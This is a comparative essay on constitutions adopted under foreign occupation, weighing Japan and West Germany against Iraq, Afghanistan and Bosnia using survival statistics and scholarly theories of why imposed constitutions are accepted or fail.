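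Schmidt told a German newspaper that his successor must keep the powers until local politicians show that they are ready to pass state laws themselves, according to Dnevni avaz's *Šmit otkrio zašto je stvarno napustio BiH* (2026). Politicians may never meet that condition if the powers are part of the reason they refuse to compromise. But the danger he had in mind is real. Milorad Dodik, who led Republika Srpska for most of the past two decades, threatened secession for years. In 2023 he signed laws rejecting the authority of the Constitutional Court and the High Representative, and in 2025 a Bosnian court convicted him of defying Schmidt's decisions and banned him from office for six years. He gave up the presidency, but his party kept control of the entity. In October Crishock warned the United Nations that Republika Srpska's policies could dissolve the country in practice, according to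 Sarajevo Times' *Crishock in UN Report* (2026).

The United States and the European Union both want to close the Office of the High Representative eventually, as the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, confirmed in Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). For now they are keeping both the High Representative and the European force. On 30 October the Security Council voted unanimously to extend the force for another year. In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered the same day, the Union's ambassador supported the High Representative and asked for an EU citizen in the post. Bosnians themselves seem weary. Only 42 per cent voted in the general election of 4 October, down from 50 per cent four years earlier, according to the High Representative's report in Slobodna Bosna's *OGLASIO SE OHR* (2026). The report attributes part of the drop to new voter-identification machines.

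Bosnia's constitution has been in force for almost 31 years without a return to war, a great achievement after the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. Serb leaders now often claim to be defending the original Dayton agreement against later impositions, so even they find parts of the text worth keeping. But this does not make the constitution self-enforcing, because its most powerful opponents have faced foreign troops since it took effect and, since December 1997, a foreign official with the power to dismiss them.

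### What happens when the enforcer leaves

Afghanistan's experience is a reason not to read too much into the 31 years that Bosnia's constitution has lasted. The Afghan constitution also lasted for years, with several elections and a working parliament, which foreign governments often cited as proof of progress. It was tested only when the foreign troops left. Bosnia's constitution has not faced that test. It might do better, since the country's two entities have no armies of their own and both would lose their hopes of joining the European Union if they fought.

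Iraq suggests that such constitutions do not always fall when their enforcers leave. Its constitution excluded a whole community more visibly than Afghanistan's did, as the province-by-province referendum results showed. But the Sunni insurgents, unlike the Taliban, had no realistic chance of governing their country. An occupier who wants a constitution to last therefore has to focus most on the excluded group that could win a war after the withdrawal, which may not be the group with the strongest grievance.

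Bosnia is the best evidence of what a longer American stay in Afghanistan might have achieved. A small foreign force and an official with wide powers, the High Representative, have kept the peace in Bosnia at modest cost, but in three decades they have not brought local leaders to a settlement they would defend on their own. Iraqi politicians had no such official to overrule them, so they had to make their own deals after 2011. The deals were corrupt and often bloody, and Iraqis still had to live with them, but they gave the main parties a stake in keeping the constitution.

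## How long occupation constitutions last: the comparative data

People remember Japan, West Germany, Iraq, Afghanistan and Bosnia largely because of how they turned out, so these cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. Elkins and colleagues tried to count every constitution adopted during or just after a foreign occupation. In their data, most occupations produce no new constitution, and those that do result tend to be short-lived.

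### How the study counted

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compiled their own list of military occupations because none existed. They used the Hague definition, under which territory is occupied when a hostile army actually has authority over it. They excluded places that had not been independent states beforehand, such as Western Sahara; partial occupations, such as Turkey's in northern Cyprus; and United Nations administrations, such as those in Cambodia and East Timor.

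To find the cases, they searched the Correlates of War data, a standard record of conflicts between states, for disputes that had reached occupation or beyond. They read about each of the roughly 1,600 possible cases and ended up with 107 occupations in 59 countries. The record stopped in 1997, so they added Afghanistan and Iraq by hand, and they admit they probably missed others.

Comparing the dates of the 107 occupations with a chronology of 801 new constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 shows that only 26 occupations produced a new constitution. Some produced several, for a total of 42 texts. Countries adopted 30 of these during the occupation and 12 in the three years after it. Russia, including the Soviet Union, was the main occupier for 14, the United States for nine and France for eight. About three in four occupations did not replace the existing constitution, and it is unclear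 whether the occupiers were respecting local wishes or did not care.

### Thirteen years, five years or three

Elkins and colleagues measure a constitution's lifespan from the day it takes effect until the country suspends or formally replaces it. They put the life expectancy of occupation constitutions at about thirteen years, compared with seventeen for all constitutions. Both figures come from a survival model, which can include constitutions that are still in force. Japan's constitution was 59 years old when the data ended in 2005, so the model counts its lifespan as at least 59 years.

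Foreign soldiers were there to protect the text for some of those thirteen years. In a short companion essay, *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2008) exclude the years under occupation and find a life expectancy of only five years.

They also write that, of the few constitutions that outlasted the occupation, half were gone within two years. This is true only of constitutions that had already been in force for some time under the occupiers. The journal version of their study, *Constitution Making in Occupied States* (2008), has a table of all 42 texts, in which ten such constitutions stayed in force after the occupiers left and five of those ended within two years. But 26 texts had some life after the occupation if one includes those adopted as the occupiers left or soon afterwards, and only eight of the 26 are listed as lasting two years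 or less. One of the eight is Iraq's 2005 constitution, which was new when the data ended and is still in force.

McElwain's *The Anomalous Life of the Japanese Constitution*, which uses data from the same project, reports an even shorter lifespan for occupation-era constitutions. Their median is 3 years, compared with 13 for democratically ratified ones. The latter figure is unrelated to the 13 years that Elkins and colleagues give for occupation constitutions.

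Part of the gap comes from the difference between a mean and a median. A few very old constitutions raise the mean but hardly affect the median. For all constitutions, the working paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2006) reports a mean lifespan of 14.9 years and a median of 8. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), reports that only half last longer than nine years.

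| Constitutions | Statistic | Years |
|---|---|---|
| All | Life expectancy from a model | 17 |
| All, in the 2006 working paper | Mean | 14.9 |
| All, in the 2006 working paper | Median | 8 |
| Occupation constitutions | Life expectancy from a model | 13 |
| Occupation constitutions, without the years under occupation | Life expectancy | 5 |
| The 42 texts in the published table | Mean | 15 |
| The 42 texts in the published table | Median | 7 |
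| Occupation-era constitutions, according to McElwain | Median | 3 |
| Democratically ratified constitutions, according to McElwain | Median | 13 |

One set of figures still has a median of 7 years and the other a median of 3. The definition of "occupation-era" probably explains most of the remaining difference. The 30 texts that countries adopted during an occupation have a median lifespan of 4 years, and the 12 that they adopted afterwards have a median of 11.5. McElwain does not define the term, but if he counted only texts adopted during an occupation, the two sets of figures nearly agree. Those texts also usually failed sooner than the later ones, even though an occupier has most control over a text while its troops are in the country.

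The table is now two decades out of date. The constitutions of Japan, Italy, Austria and Iraq are still in force, and Afghanistan's lasted until 2021. Updating those five entries raises the mean lifespan from 15 years to nearly 18, but the median, which better reflects the typical case, rises only from 7 to 7.5.

### Who wrote the survivors

Five of the 42 texts lasted for fifty years or more after the occupier left.

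| Text | Years in force by 2005 | Years after the occupation | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, 1870 | 70 | 64 | A Paraguayan convention, borrowing heavily from Argentina |
| Japan, 1946 | 59 | 53 | American officers, with changes by the Japanese |
| Italy, 1947 | 58 | 58 | An elected Italian assembly |
| Austria, 1955 | 50 | 50 | Austrians, mostly in 1920 |
| Mexico, 1867 | 50 | 50 | A Mexican congress, before the French invaded |

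Japan's is the only one of the five constitutions that the occupier drafted. Mexico's hardly belongs on the list. French troops had installed an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, as emperor of Mexico, and his constitutional statute of 1865 lasted two years. After Benito Juárez's government had defeated and shot him, it went back to the liberal constitution of 1857. The table counts that constitution as a product of the occupation, although the occupation's opponents restored it.

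Italians elected their constituent assembly in June 1946, more than a year after the fighting ended, and Communists, Socialists and Christian Democrats wrote the constitution together. Austria restored its 1920 constitution in 1945 and still uses it, so it is unclear why the table lists Austria separately under 1945 and 1955. Paraguay's convention, however, met while Brazilian troops occupied the country after a catastrophic war, which makes it the nearest parallel to Bonn.

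The same problem affects some shorter-lived texts. France's 1946 constitution is in the table because the Germans had left two years earlier, and Turkey's 1924 constitution is there although Turkish nationalists wrote it after driving out the occupiers. A definition based only on timing groups imposed constitutions with acts of liberation.

Elkins and colleagues do not explain why they leave out West Germany's Basic Law. They may have excluded it because they require the occupied country to have been an independent state before the occupation, and West Germany was a new state. The Basic Law would have been 56 years old in 2005, fifty of those years after the Occupation Statute ended, which would make it a sixth long-lived case. Including it would raise the mean by about a year. There would still be only one long-lived constitution drafted by the occupier, because Germans wrote the Basic Law.

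The table also appears to contain errors. It lists Bolivia as Paraguay's occupier, where Brazil was evidently meant, and France as Italy's, although the Allied armies there were mainly American and British. It extends the occupation of Turkey to 1945, although Allied troops left in 1923. The companion essay has the same total of 42 occupation constitutions, but mentions a German one from 1919 and a Lithuanian one from 1938 that are not in the table. Mistakes like these probably do not affect the overall pattern, but they could change a difference of a year or two between averages.

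### Texts that outside force kept alive

The table lists a lifespan of 40 years each for Hungary's communist constitution of 1949 and Poland's of 1952. Only three of Poland's years, and none of Hungary's, came after the occupation. Bulgaria's constitution of 1947 has a lifespan of 24 years, all counted as post-occupation because the table dates the end of the Soviet occupation to 1945, although Bulgaria stayed in the Soviet bloc for decades. The length of time these constitutions lasted is no evidence that Hungarians, Poles or Bulgarians accepted them.

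They also raise the average. Without the four long-lived texts that the occupier did not draft, the mean for the remaining 38 is about 11 years. Without the Hungarian, Polish and Bulgarian texts as well, it is about 9, and without Japan it is 7. These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, since a consistent correction would also remove short-lived texts that no occupier imposed. Still, the average of thirteen or fifteen years depends heavily on constitutions that have little in common with Japan's.

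Cuba, the paper's cautionary example of outside enforcement, is not in the table either, because it was a Spanish colony until the Americans occupied it. Within a few years, the United States used its right to intervene under the Platt Amendment. In 1906, after a disputed election, the opposition Liberals rebelled and President Tomás Estrada Palma asked Washington for troops. American envoys proposed a compromise, but Estrada Palma resigned instead. This left Cuba without a government, and the Americans ran the country until 1909.

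The Cuban rebels had reason to hope that the Americans would order a new election, and the president had reason to hope that they would save him. Yet the constitution lasted about three decades, more than twice the life expectancy that Elkins and colleagues calculate for occupation constitutions. A constitution can last a long time under a foreign guarantee even if the country's politics are a poor model for others.

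### How much occupiers change the text

Two tests by Elkins and colleagues suggest that occupied countries mostly get constitutions close to the ones they had before, rather than copies of the occupier's.

The first test compares 92 rights. For any two constitutions, let *a* be the number of rights that both contain, *d* the number that neither contains, and *b* and *c* the numbers that only one or only the other contains. The measure of similarity, Pearson's phi, is

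φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The phi coefficient (φ) runs from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for perfect disagreement. Suppose two constitutions share 30 rights and both omit 40, while 12 rights appear only in the first and 10 only in the second. Then φ = (1,200 − 120) / √(42 × 50 × 40 × 52), or about 0.52.

By this measure, the Meiji Constitution is the closest match to Japan's 1946 constitution among 63 that were in force at the time or earlier. The American constitution comes sixth. For Iraq's 2005 constitution, the American one ranks 176th out of 191, and most of the closest matches are in Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia.

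The rankings are more useful than the scores. The average score is −0.35 over all pairs and −0.28 for occupied countries and their occupiers. An overall average that low is hard to make sense of, because hundreds of constitutions cannot all disagree with one another. If one is the opposite of a second, and the second is the opposite of a third, the first and third must be alike. The scale may have been shifted in some way that the paper does not describe.

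The second test, in the companion essay, covers 112 topics, from the choice of the executive to the national motto. It measures the share of topics that two constitutions either both address or both omit.

| Pair | Share of topics that match |
|---|---|
| Average pair with no occupation between them | 70% |
| Average occupied country and its occupier | 75% |
| Afghanistan 2004 and the United States | 58% |
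| Japan 1946 and the United States | 73% |
| Average new constitution and its predecessor | 81% |
| Average occupation constitution and its predecessor | 80% |
| Japan 1946 and the Meiji Constitution | 81% |

On this measure, the Meiji Constitution ranks only eighth out of 62 in similarity to Japan's 1946 constitution. The two rankings do not conflict, because one covers only rights and the other covers everything a constitution might include. The 81 per cent is more striking, because MacArthur's staff wrote the draft in a week, in English, and it still followed its predecessor's topics as closely as the average new constitution does.

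Elkins and colleagues conclude that the Japanese text has a "distinctively domestic stamp". That is true of its outline, but neither test measures the change that mattered most. The Meiji Constitution and its successor match on the topic of the emperor because both have a chapter on him, although he is sovereign in the first and a symbol in the second. The test of rights counts a right as present even if the text restricts it. The Meiji Constitution protected speech only within the limits of the law, which let the government censor whatever it liked, yet it would score the same as a constitution that guaranteed free speech. Because the tests rate the 1889 and 1946 constitutions as similar, we can learn little from them about what the Americans imposed.

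The tests also give equal weight to every clause, and occupiers may care about very few. In Haiti, the Americans wanted foreigners to be able to own land, which Haitian constitutions had forbidden since independence. The Haitian legislature resisted, and American marines dissolved it. A new constitution, written largely in the State Department, then passed in a vote under marine supervision in 1918, officially with about 99 per cent in favour. It lasted fourteen years. Haiti and Japan are the two clearest cases of an American draft in the data, and of the two, only Haiti held a popular vote. The paper suggests that insisting on a few crucial provisions may be an occupier's best strategy, given the poor odds for anything it transplants. MacArthur's three points would fit this strategy, but so would the land clause in Haiti, where the constitution did not outlast the occupation.

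### Did occupation shorten their lives?

The gap between thirteen and seventeen years is small compared with the variation between constitutions. In the 2006 working paper, the lifespans of all constitutions have a standard deviation of 22.6 years. With 42 texts, the standard error of an average is roughly 22.6 / √42, or 3.5 years, so a four-year gap is only slightly larger than the error expected from chance alone. The real uncertainty is greater because the 42 texts are not independent. Seven are from Afghanistan, where one failure tended to lead to the next. The sharper drop, to five years without the occupier, is better evidence that something goes wrong, but the calculation behind it is not shown.

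Occupied countries also differ from most others. Most had just lost a war, and Elkins and colleagues estimate that defeat alone raises the chance of a new constitution by about half. Many were also unstable long before they were occupied. Constitutions in Western Europe have lasted 32 years on average, while Haiti and the Dominican Republic have at times written a new one about every three years. Haiti's three occupation constitutions lasted 14, 3 and 11 years, which is poor by world standards but rather good for Haiti.

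This is a selection effect. The countries that end up with occupation constitutions differ from other countries in ways that would shorten a constitution's life anyway, so in a simple comparison, some of the damage already done by war and weak government looks like an effect of occupation. Elkins and colleagues tried to separate these causes in the working paper. Once they accounted for regime change, coups and similar shocks, being occupied had no clear effect on whether a country replaced its constitution. However, they tested whether occupation ends the existing constitution, not whether a constitution written under occupation is weaker.

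The same paper also tested the effect of consent more directly. It predicted that constitutions would last longer if voters had approved them or elected the convention that wrote them, but it found no clear effect. It suggests that governments often hold such votes for show, as the Americans did in Haiti. The paper was an early draft, and McElwain's medians of 13 and 3 years suggest that voter approval does help. But those medians don't adjust for differences between countries, and a country that can hold an honest referendum is usually calmer and richer than one under military rule.

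McElwain also reports that constitutions amended at least once have a median lifespan of 22 years, compared with 3 years for those never amended. Some of this difference would appear even if amendment did nothing to help constitutions survive, because a constitution that lasts only three years has little time to be amended. Amendment may well help too, as the working paper also found.

### Governments installed from outside

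Other researchers have studied what happens to democracy after foreign intervention or regime change, with or without a new constitution. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs, writing for the Hoover Institution, counted more than 35 American interventions in developing countries since the Second World War. They found that only one, in Colombia, was followed by a stable democracy within ten years. They argue that an elected leader who intervenes abroad wants a government there that will adopt policies popular with voters at home. A dictator who depends on the intervener can deliver those policies more reliably than a president who has to please his own people.

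The explanation is persuasive for Cold War Guatemala or Iran, but the count is weaker evidence than it appears. It covers only developing countries, so it excludes Japan and West Germany. It also includes the intervention in Colombia, which was help with a war on drugs in a country that already held competitive elections. Studies that define intervention this broadly mix full occupations with much smaller operations.

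Andrew Enterline and Michael Greig studied how long imposed democracies survive and found that weakly democratic ones usually failed, while strongly democratic ones were much more likely to last. Japan and West Germany are in the stronger group. It is hard to know how much the strong institutions helped, because an occupier can set them up more easily in a country already suited to them.

*Forced to Be Free?*, by Monten and Downes, examines seventy cases from the twentieth century in which a foreign power changed another country's regime, and compares the targets with similar countries that had no such change. Even interveners that sponsored elections and other democratic reforms had little success in producing democracy unless the country was already economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in representative government.

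Seventy cases are a small sample for separating the effects of three conditions that tend to occur together, and two of the successes, Japan and West Germany, strongly influence the result. The result also does not measure whether people regard the new order as rightful. But it does illustrate the selection effect. According to a policy brief on the study from Harvard's Belfer Center, weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

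Overthrowing a government can also lead to civil war. Downes's essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40 per cent of countries where outsiders changed the regime had a civil war within ten years. One of his examples is Hungary in 1919, where a Romanian invasion brought down Béla Kun's communist government and his successor's forces killed about 5,000 supposed communists and their supporters. The 40 per cent figure needs the same caution as the lifespans, since a government that foreigners can topple may already have been close to civil war. Japan and West Germany had no civil war after 1945, and in both countries a modern state had governed the population for generations before the occupation.

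## Which conditions separate the accepted constitutions from the others

Japan and West Germany differed from Iraq, Afghanistan and Bosnia in many ways, and researchers disagree about which differences mattered. A condition that explains acceptance should have been present in both successes and absent from the other three countries. The table lists the conditions that researchers and officials mention most. Its entries are simplified, and readers could reasonably dispute several of them.

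| Condition | Japan | West Germany | Iraq | Afghanistan | Bosnia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total defeat discredited the old regime | Yes | Partly, since many still admired it | Regime destroyed, but few had believed in it | No, the Taliban regrouped | No side lost outright |
| Working state and civil service | Yes | Yes, in the states and cities | Yes, until the occupier purged it | Weak | Split between the warring sides |
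| Earlier constitutional government | Yes, from 1890 | Yes, including Weimar | Some, before 1958 | Some, mainly 1964 to 1973 | Very little |
| Little ethnic division | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Local authors with a stake in the text | Few | Yes | Yes, but hardly any Sunni Arabs | Yes, but no Taliban | Wartime leaders, with foreign drafters |
| Few and limited demands | No | Several, some open to bargaining | Few on content, strict on timing | Few | No |
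| Shared outside threat and a guarantee | Yes | Yes | No shared threat | Doubtful | No, neighbours backed rival sides |
| Aid and growth | Little aid, fast growth later | Moderate aid, fast growth | High aid, growth from oil | Little aid at first, then a lot | Very high aid, quick recovery |
| Occupier's departure | Rule ended in 1952, troops stayed | Rule ended in 1955, troops stayed | Rule ended in 2004, troops left in 2011 | Troops left in 2021 | Not yet |
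| Practical power to revise the text | Yes, unused | Yes, often used | Local vetoes block it | Never workable | Local vetoes block it |

### Total defeat

Elkins and colleagues think Japan's defeat left a vacuum of belief. Many Japanese had revered the emperor as divine, and when he renounced his divinity there was room for liberal democracy. Most Iraqis had never believed in Saddam Hussein and were glad to see him go, so his fall left their religious and ethnic loyalties in place. If this is right, a bad ideology that people sincerely hold may be easier to replace than a regime that rules by fear, as long as its defeat is total.

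Physical exhaustion also mattered, according to Dobbins (2003). In *America's Role in Nation-Building*, which summarizes a study he led at the American research institute RAND, he writes that years of bombing had left the Japanese tired of war and unwilling to contest the result. He suggests that the quicker and less bloody a victory is, the harder the occupation will be. His team counted no American combat deaths during the occupations of Germany and Japan, but it also counted none in Bosnia, where the war had ended in a negotiated draw.

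The vacuum theory fits West Germany badly, because about half of West Germans still thought well of Nazism years after its defeat. Mathewson adds that discredit wears off. Japan's old politicians stayed out of office only while the occupation banned them, and one of them, Kishi, was prime minister by 1957. In Germany, the defeat of 1918 discredited the emperor's supporters, but signing the Treaty of Versailles soon discredited the democrats too. The German example is weaker, because the Allies never conquered Germany in 1918 and its generals could pretend the army had not lost. Total defeat certainly removed the people who could have fought the new order, but there is much less evidence that it changed what everyone else believed.

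### What the occupier inherited

The existence of a working state fits the five cases better. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), from the American agency that audited spending in Afghanistan, contrasts that country with postwar Europe and Japan, where the United States was restoring modern economies that war had damaged. In Afghanistan, the United States often tried to create kinds of institutions that the country had never had and that Afghans could not sustain. Iraq had a functioning bureaucracy and army in 2003, but the occupier purged the bureaucracy and dissolved the army.

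Mathewson doubts that keeping old institutions helps. The Americans kept much of the Japanese colonial system in South Korea after 1945, including its police, with poor results, while West Germany's national institutions were new. But Koreans hated the colonial police, and the new West German government could rely on experienced officials in the states and cities. The Weimar Republic is a better counterexample, since it inherited one of the best civil services in Europe and lasted only fourteen years, which shows that a working state is not enough.

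The effect of earlier constitutional government is harder to judge because all the countries had some experience of it, except perhaps Bosnia. The Daily Economy's *80 Years After Total Surrender, Japan's Strong Institutions Still Deliver* (2025) argues that Japan succeeded because its new constitution built on the Meiji Constitution and repaired its worst flaw. The Meiji Constitution had put the armed forces directly under the emperor, which let officers bring down civilian cabinets in the 1930s, until the new constitution put civilians in charge. This explains well why the repair worked, but the essay's contrast with the Philippines is poor. Filipinos had elected a legislature since 1907 and had a constitution from 1935, so their experience counts against the theory. Yet the essay claims that they had no constitutional tradition at independence in 1946, and that this is why their democracy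 gave way to dictatorship in 1972.

Elkins and colleagues also point to ethnic division, which they found is associated with shorter-lived constitutions in general. In the table, it perfectly separates the two successes from the other three countries. But they caution that India is deeply divided and has kept its constitution, and that people often overstate Japan's homogeneity. Nineteenth-century governments created some of that homogeneity, and if their programme had gone differently, Japanese people might still identify mainly with their ancestors' feudal domains. Ethnic division can therefore result from political arrangements as well as obstruct them. Bosnia's constitution, for example, distributes offices by ethnic group, which gives politicians a strong incentive to keep the groups apart.

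Their last inherited factor is a habit of selective borrowing. Even when Japan was almost closed to foreigners, Japanese scholars studied Dutch books that came in through Nagasaki, and the Meiji governments later borrowed from several European countries. Another round of borrowing in 1946 therefore seemed natural. In the Arab world, they argue, people had learned from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to see occupation as something to resist.

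Cultural explanations like this one are easy to produce once the result is known. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, many American planners in 1945 doubted that the Germans or the Japanese had the right cultural background for democracy. Had Japan's democracy failed, scholars could have blamed emperor worship and the anti-Western nationalism of the 1930s. A list written beforehand deserves more trust. Two months before the invasion of Iraq, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Occupation of Iraq?* (2003) named four factors from Japan and Germany that could matter there, and Iraq turned out to be short of all four: acceptance of American goals, homogeneity, the ability of the occupied to manage their own affairs, and international legitimacy.

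### Authorship and the occupier's demands

Local authorship does not separate the accepted constitutions from the others. Americans wrote Japan's draft, while Afghans wrote most of their own constitution and Iraqi party leaders negotiated theirs. If acceptance depended on local authorship, only Bosnia's constitution should have been less accepted than Japan's.

Who wrote the constitution mattered less than whether the groups that could wreck the settlement gained anything from it. The main political camps in Japan and West Germany did, while the Taliban got nothing from Afghanistan's constitution and Iraq's Sunni Arabs got very little from theirs. Local drafters usually know better than foreigners what each group needs, so local authorship may still help, but Iraq's Kurdish and Shia negotiators knew exactly what the Sunnis wanted and outvoted them.

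Feldman and others advise occupiers to make few demands, because people will reject provisions that serve a foreign power. Hartz (2013), in *Constitutional Provisions in the Occupier's Interest*, uses Article 9 as a counterexample. It served American security, and Japan's conservative leaders disliked it, yet it has survived. Hartz thinks an unwelcome value can gain acceptance if the text is safe from revision long enough for people to get used to living by it and for courts and governments to interpret it to suit the country's own interests.

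Hartz is right that a large and selfish demand can succeed, but time alone doesn't explain why. Bosnians have lived with their ethnic quotas for 31 years and still haven't come to like them. Article 9, unlike the quotas, was something like what a great many Japanese already wanted, because they were tired of war. It also became much less demanding once Japan had an army again. The occupier's demands in Iraq and Afghanistan were modest by comparison, so limiting demands is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance. It seems to matter more whether a large part of the population already wants what the occupier is asking for.

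### Mathewson's threat model

Mathewson gives most weight to international threats. An occupier is usually the greatest danger the occupied people face, because it has just defeated them, is far stronger, and has troops in their streets. To make the occupation worth having, the occupier must provide more security and welfare than its presence takes away. Mathewson calls this surplus the "marginal value" of the occupation.

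He looks for three conditions. Another state must threaten the country, so that the occupier can offer protection. The occupier must oppose that state, preferably through substantial commitments such as troops and bases, because promises are easy to make. The occupier must also improve daily life. When all three conditions hold, local politicians who work within the new system can take credit for the improvement, and extremists lose the grievances that bring them support. The occupier's early actions shape opinion most, because people know least about its intentions at the start. Harm also makes a stronger impression than help, so later generosity may not make up for early cruelty.

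Of the four countries compared, West Germany and Japan had all three conditions, with the Soviet Union as the threat. By contrast, the victors of the First World War took reparations from Weimar Germany, and French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923. The Locarno security pact of 1925 came too late to repair the damage. In South Korea, the Americans offered no alliance until after the North invaded in 1950, and many Koreans thought the United States favoured Japan, their former colonial ruler.

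The model also fits Iraq fairly well, since a threat unites a country only if all the main groups fear it. Iran was the obvious outside threat, but several of the Shia parties that came to power had spent years in exile there and did not see it as an enemy. Bosnia, which Mathewson does not cover, fits too, since Serbia threatened the Bosniaks but supported the Bosnian Serbs. Afghanistan is harder to classify because the Taliban were Afghans with a base in Pakistan. Mathewson correctly predicted in 2013 that democracy would not take hold there, but he partly blamed a force that he wrongly said had never exceeded 20,000 troops. RAND's *Outcome and Input Data for 26 Post-WWII and Post Cold War Interventions* (2020) gives a peak of 132,000 in 2011.

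South Korea after 1953 is the main problem for the model. It had a hostile neighbour, an American treaty, American troops and a great deal of aid, and so met all the model's conditions. Yet it was under authoritarian rule for most of the period until 1987, and its rulers repeatedly rewrote the constitution. Mathewson's study of the country stops in 1950, so it does not cover these years. An outside threat can give people a reason to support whoever defends them, whether that is a military ruler or an elected parliament.

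### Aid and growth

Many people believe the United States bought success in Germany and Japan with money it would not spend elsewhere. Dobbins makes a careful version of this argument. He concedes that history, wealth and homogeneity matter, but concludes that among the things an occupier can control, the level of effort in time, troops and money matters most. He mainly contrasts Kosovo with Afghanistan. By 2003 Kosovo had received 25 times as much money per person and 50 times as many troops as Afghanistan.

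The table below gives aid per person so that countries of different sizes can be compared fairly. The first column of figures covers aid from all outside sources. Its figures come from *Lessons Learned*, a chapter of the RAND study, with two exceptions. The Bosnian figure comes from The Wilson Quarterly's *A Formula for Iraq*, and the Japanese figure is RAND's total of $4.1 billion divided by about 76 million people. The last column covers only American aid, calculated by dividing totals from the Congressional Research Service and SIGAR by rough average populations of 50 million West Germans, 80 million Japanese, 27 million Iraqis and 30 million Afghans.

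| Country | Aid per person over the first two years (2001 dollars) | American aid per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | A little over $200 | $84, 1946 to 1952 |
| Japan | About $55 | $27, 1946 to 1952 |
| Bosnia | $1,390 | No comparable figure |
| Afghanistan | About the same as Japan, for 2002 alone | $240, 2002 to 2021 |
| Iraq | No comparable figure | $380, 2003 to 2006 |

The last column is in 2005 dollars except for Afghanistan, where SIGAR's total is not adjusted for inflation. Much of the money for Iraq and Afghanistan also went to their armies and police. Without security spending, which was $88.8 billion for Afghanistan in SIGAR's *Funding Tables* (2025), the figures fall to about $90 for Afghanistan and about $210 for Iraq. Even so, Afghans received about as much American aid per person each year as West Germans, and more than three times as much as the Japanese.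 The German and Japanese figures also overstate the help those countries received. Both paid towards the cost of the occupying troops, West Germany later repaid a third of its aid, and most of Japan's aid was food and farm supplies.

Troop numbers don't separate the accepted constitutions from the others either. At their peak there were about 89 foreign soldiers per thousand people in Germany, 17.5 in Bosnia, 6.4 in Iraq and 4.9 in Japan. RAND lists 29.7 for Afghanistan, but that appears to be the population in millions, entered in the wrong column. Dividing 132,000 soldiers by 29.7 million people gives 4.4 per thousand, close to the Japanese figure. RAND's *What Have We Learned About Establishing Internal Security in Nation-Building?* gives a rough guideline of at least $250 per person over two years and 10 soldiers per thousand people, but Japan, one of the two cases RAND considers great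 successes, met neither threshold.

Afghanistan has since tested Dobbins's argument. When he wrote, the country had about 14,000 foreign troops and very little aid, and he expected such a small effort to produce poor results. Troop numbers and aid then rose enormously, but the state still collapsed. SIGAR found that pressure to spend quickly increased corruption and made the programmes less effective. Several former officials told SIGAR that success may never have been possible, whatever the strategy or budget.

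Growth is a more plausible explanation than aid, but it came after the constitutions. According to *Lessons Learned*, Japan's income per person was still only 80 per cent of its 1939 level when the occupation ended in 1952. It did not recover fully until 1956, nine years after the constitution took effect, and the recovery owed a lot to American orders for the Korean War. In Germany, income per person rose from 75 per cent of its prewar level in 1946 to 175 per cent in 1953, mostly after the Basic Law was drafted. Prosperity therefore cannot have persuaded anyone to adopt either constitution. It did help people accept the constitutions afterwards, and in West Germany support in the polls rose with it. This effect has limits. In Bosnia, income per person nearly tripled between 1995 and 2002, but politicians went on blocking one another.

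### Leaving, and letting go of the text

American troops never left Germany or Japan. Dobbins points out that the United States had pulled out of its clear failures, Somalia and Haiti, and was still present in the other cases. He concludes that leaving early guarantees failure, although staying does not guarantee success, and that no enforced democracy has taken hold in under five years.

Ruling a country is separate from protecting it. In Japan and West Germany, the occupiers gave up the power to overrule the government after seven to ten years but kept defending the country from outside attack. Afghanistan lost foreign protection while it still depended on it. Iraq lost it in 2011 and needed it again three years later. In Bosnia, foreigners can still overrule the government and still protect the country, so its politicians have never had to govern without them.

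The power to revise the text follows a similar pattern. Once the occupations ended, Germans and Japanese could change any clause if they had the votes, except the core principles that the Germans had themselves put beyond amendment. Hartz objects that a former occupier still has influence over a country that depends on it, and describes American interference with Japan's Supreme Court before its 1959 Sunakawa ruling on Article 9. But by then the Americans wanted the article weakened, so their influence hardly explains why voters kept it.

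In the other three countries, the law allowed revision but in practice it was out of reach. Iraqi provinces and Bosnian ethnic groups can veto changes. An Afghan amendment needed a *loya jirga* that included the heads of district councils, which were never elected. This condition therefore fits all five cases, but trust between groups may explain the pattern. Groups that trust one another can agree on a workable amendment rule, and they are also more likely to accept their constitution.

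### What two successes can prove

Two successes provide very little evidence about what causes acceptance. Suppose a condition is unrelated to acceptance and each country has a one-half chance of having it. The chance that both successes have it and the other three countries lack it is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. With ten such conditions, the chance that at least one fits this pattern by luck is 1 − (31/32)^10, or about 27 per cent. The true risk is higher, because researchers mostly chose the conditions after they knew how the countries had turned out.

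Japan and West Germany both had a working state, little ethnic division, a common enemy, a protector and the power to amend, while none of the other three countries had all of these. Comparing the five countries therefore can't establish which conditions led to acceptance. The two successes are also not independent, since the same victor occupied both countries after the same war and defended them against the same rival.

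The cases are more useful for showing which conditions are not necessary or not sufficient. Japan accepted its constitution with little aid, few local authors and an occupier that made sweeping demands, so acceptance does not strictly require large sums of money, local authorship or modest demands, although any of them might help. Weimar's constitution failed even with a good civil service, and South Korea's failed even with a foreign threat and an American guarantee, so neither set of conditions is sufficient.

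### What an occupier can make, find or concede

An occupier can create some of these conditions, such as aid and a promise to defend the country. It can also inflict total defeat, but in Japan that meant burning cities full of civilians, which nobody could justify as a way to get a better constitution.

Other conditions must already exist. An occupier cannot quickly create a competent civil service, decades of parliamentary experience or a population without bitter ethnic divisions, and it cannot supply an enemy that every group fears. It can, however, destroy what already exists, as Bremer did with the Iraqi army. Elkins and colleagues conclude that the key variables lie "within the society that must live under the constitutional regime". SIGAR's account of Afghanistan and the weak link between money and results both support this conclusion.

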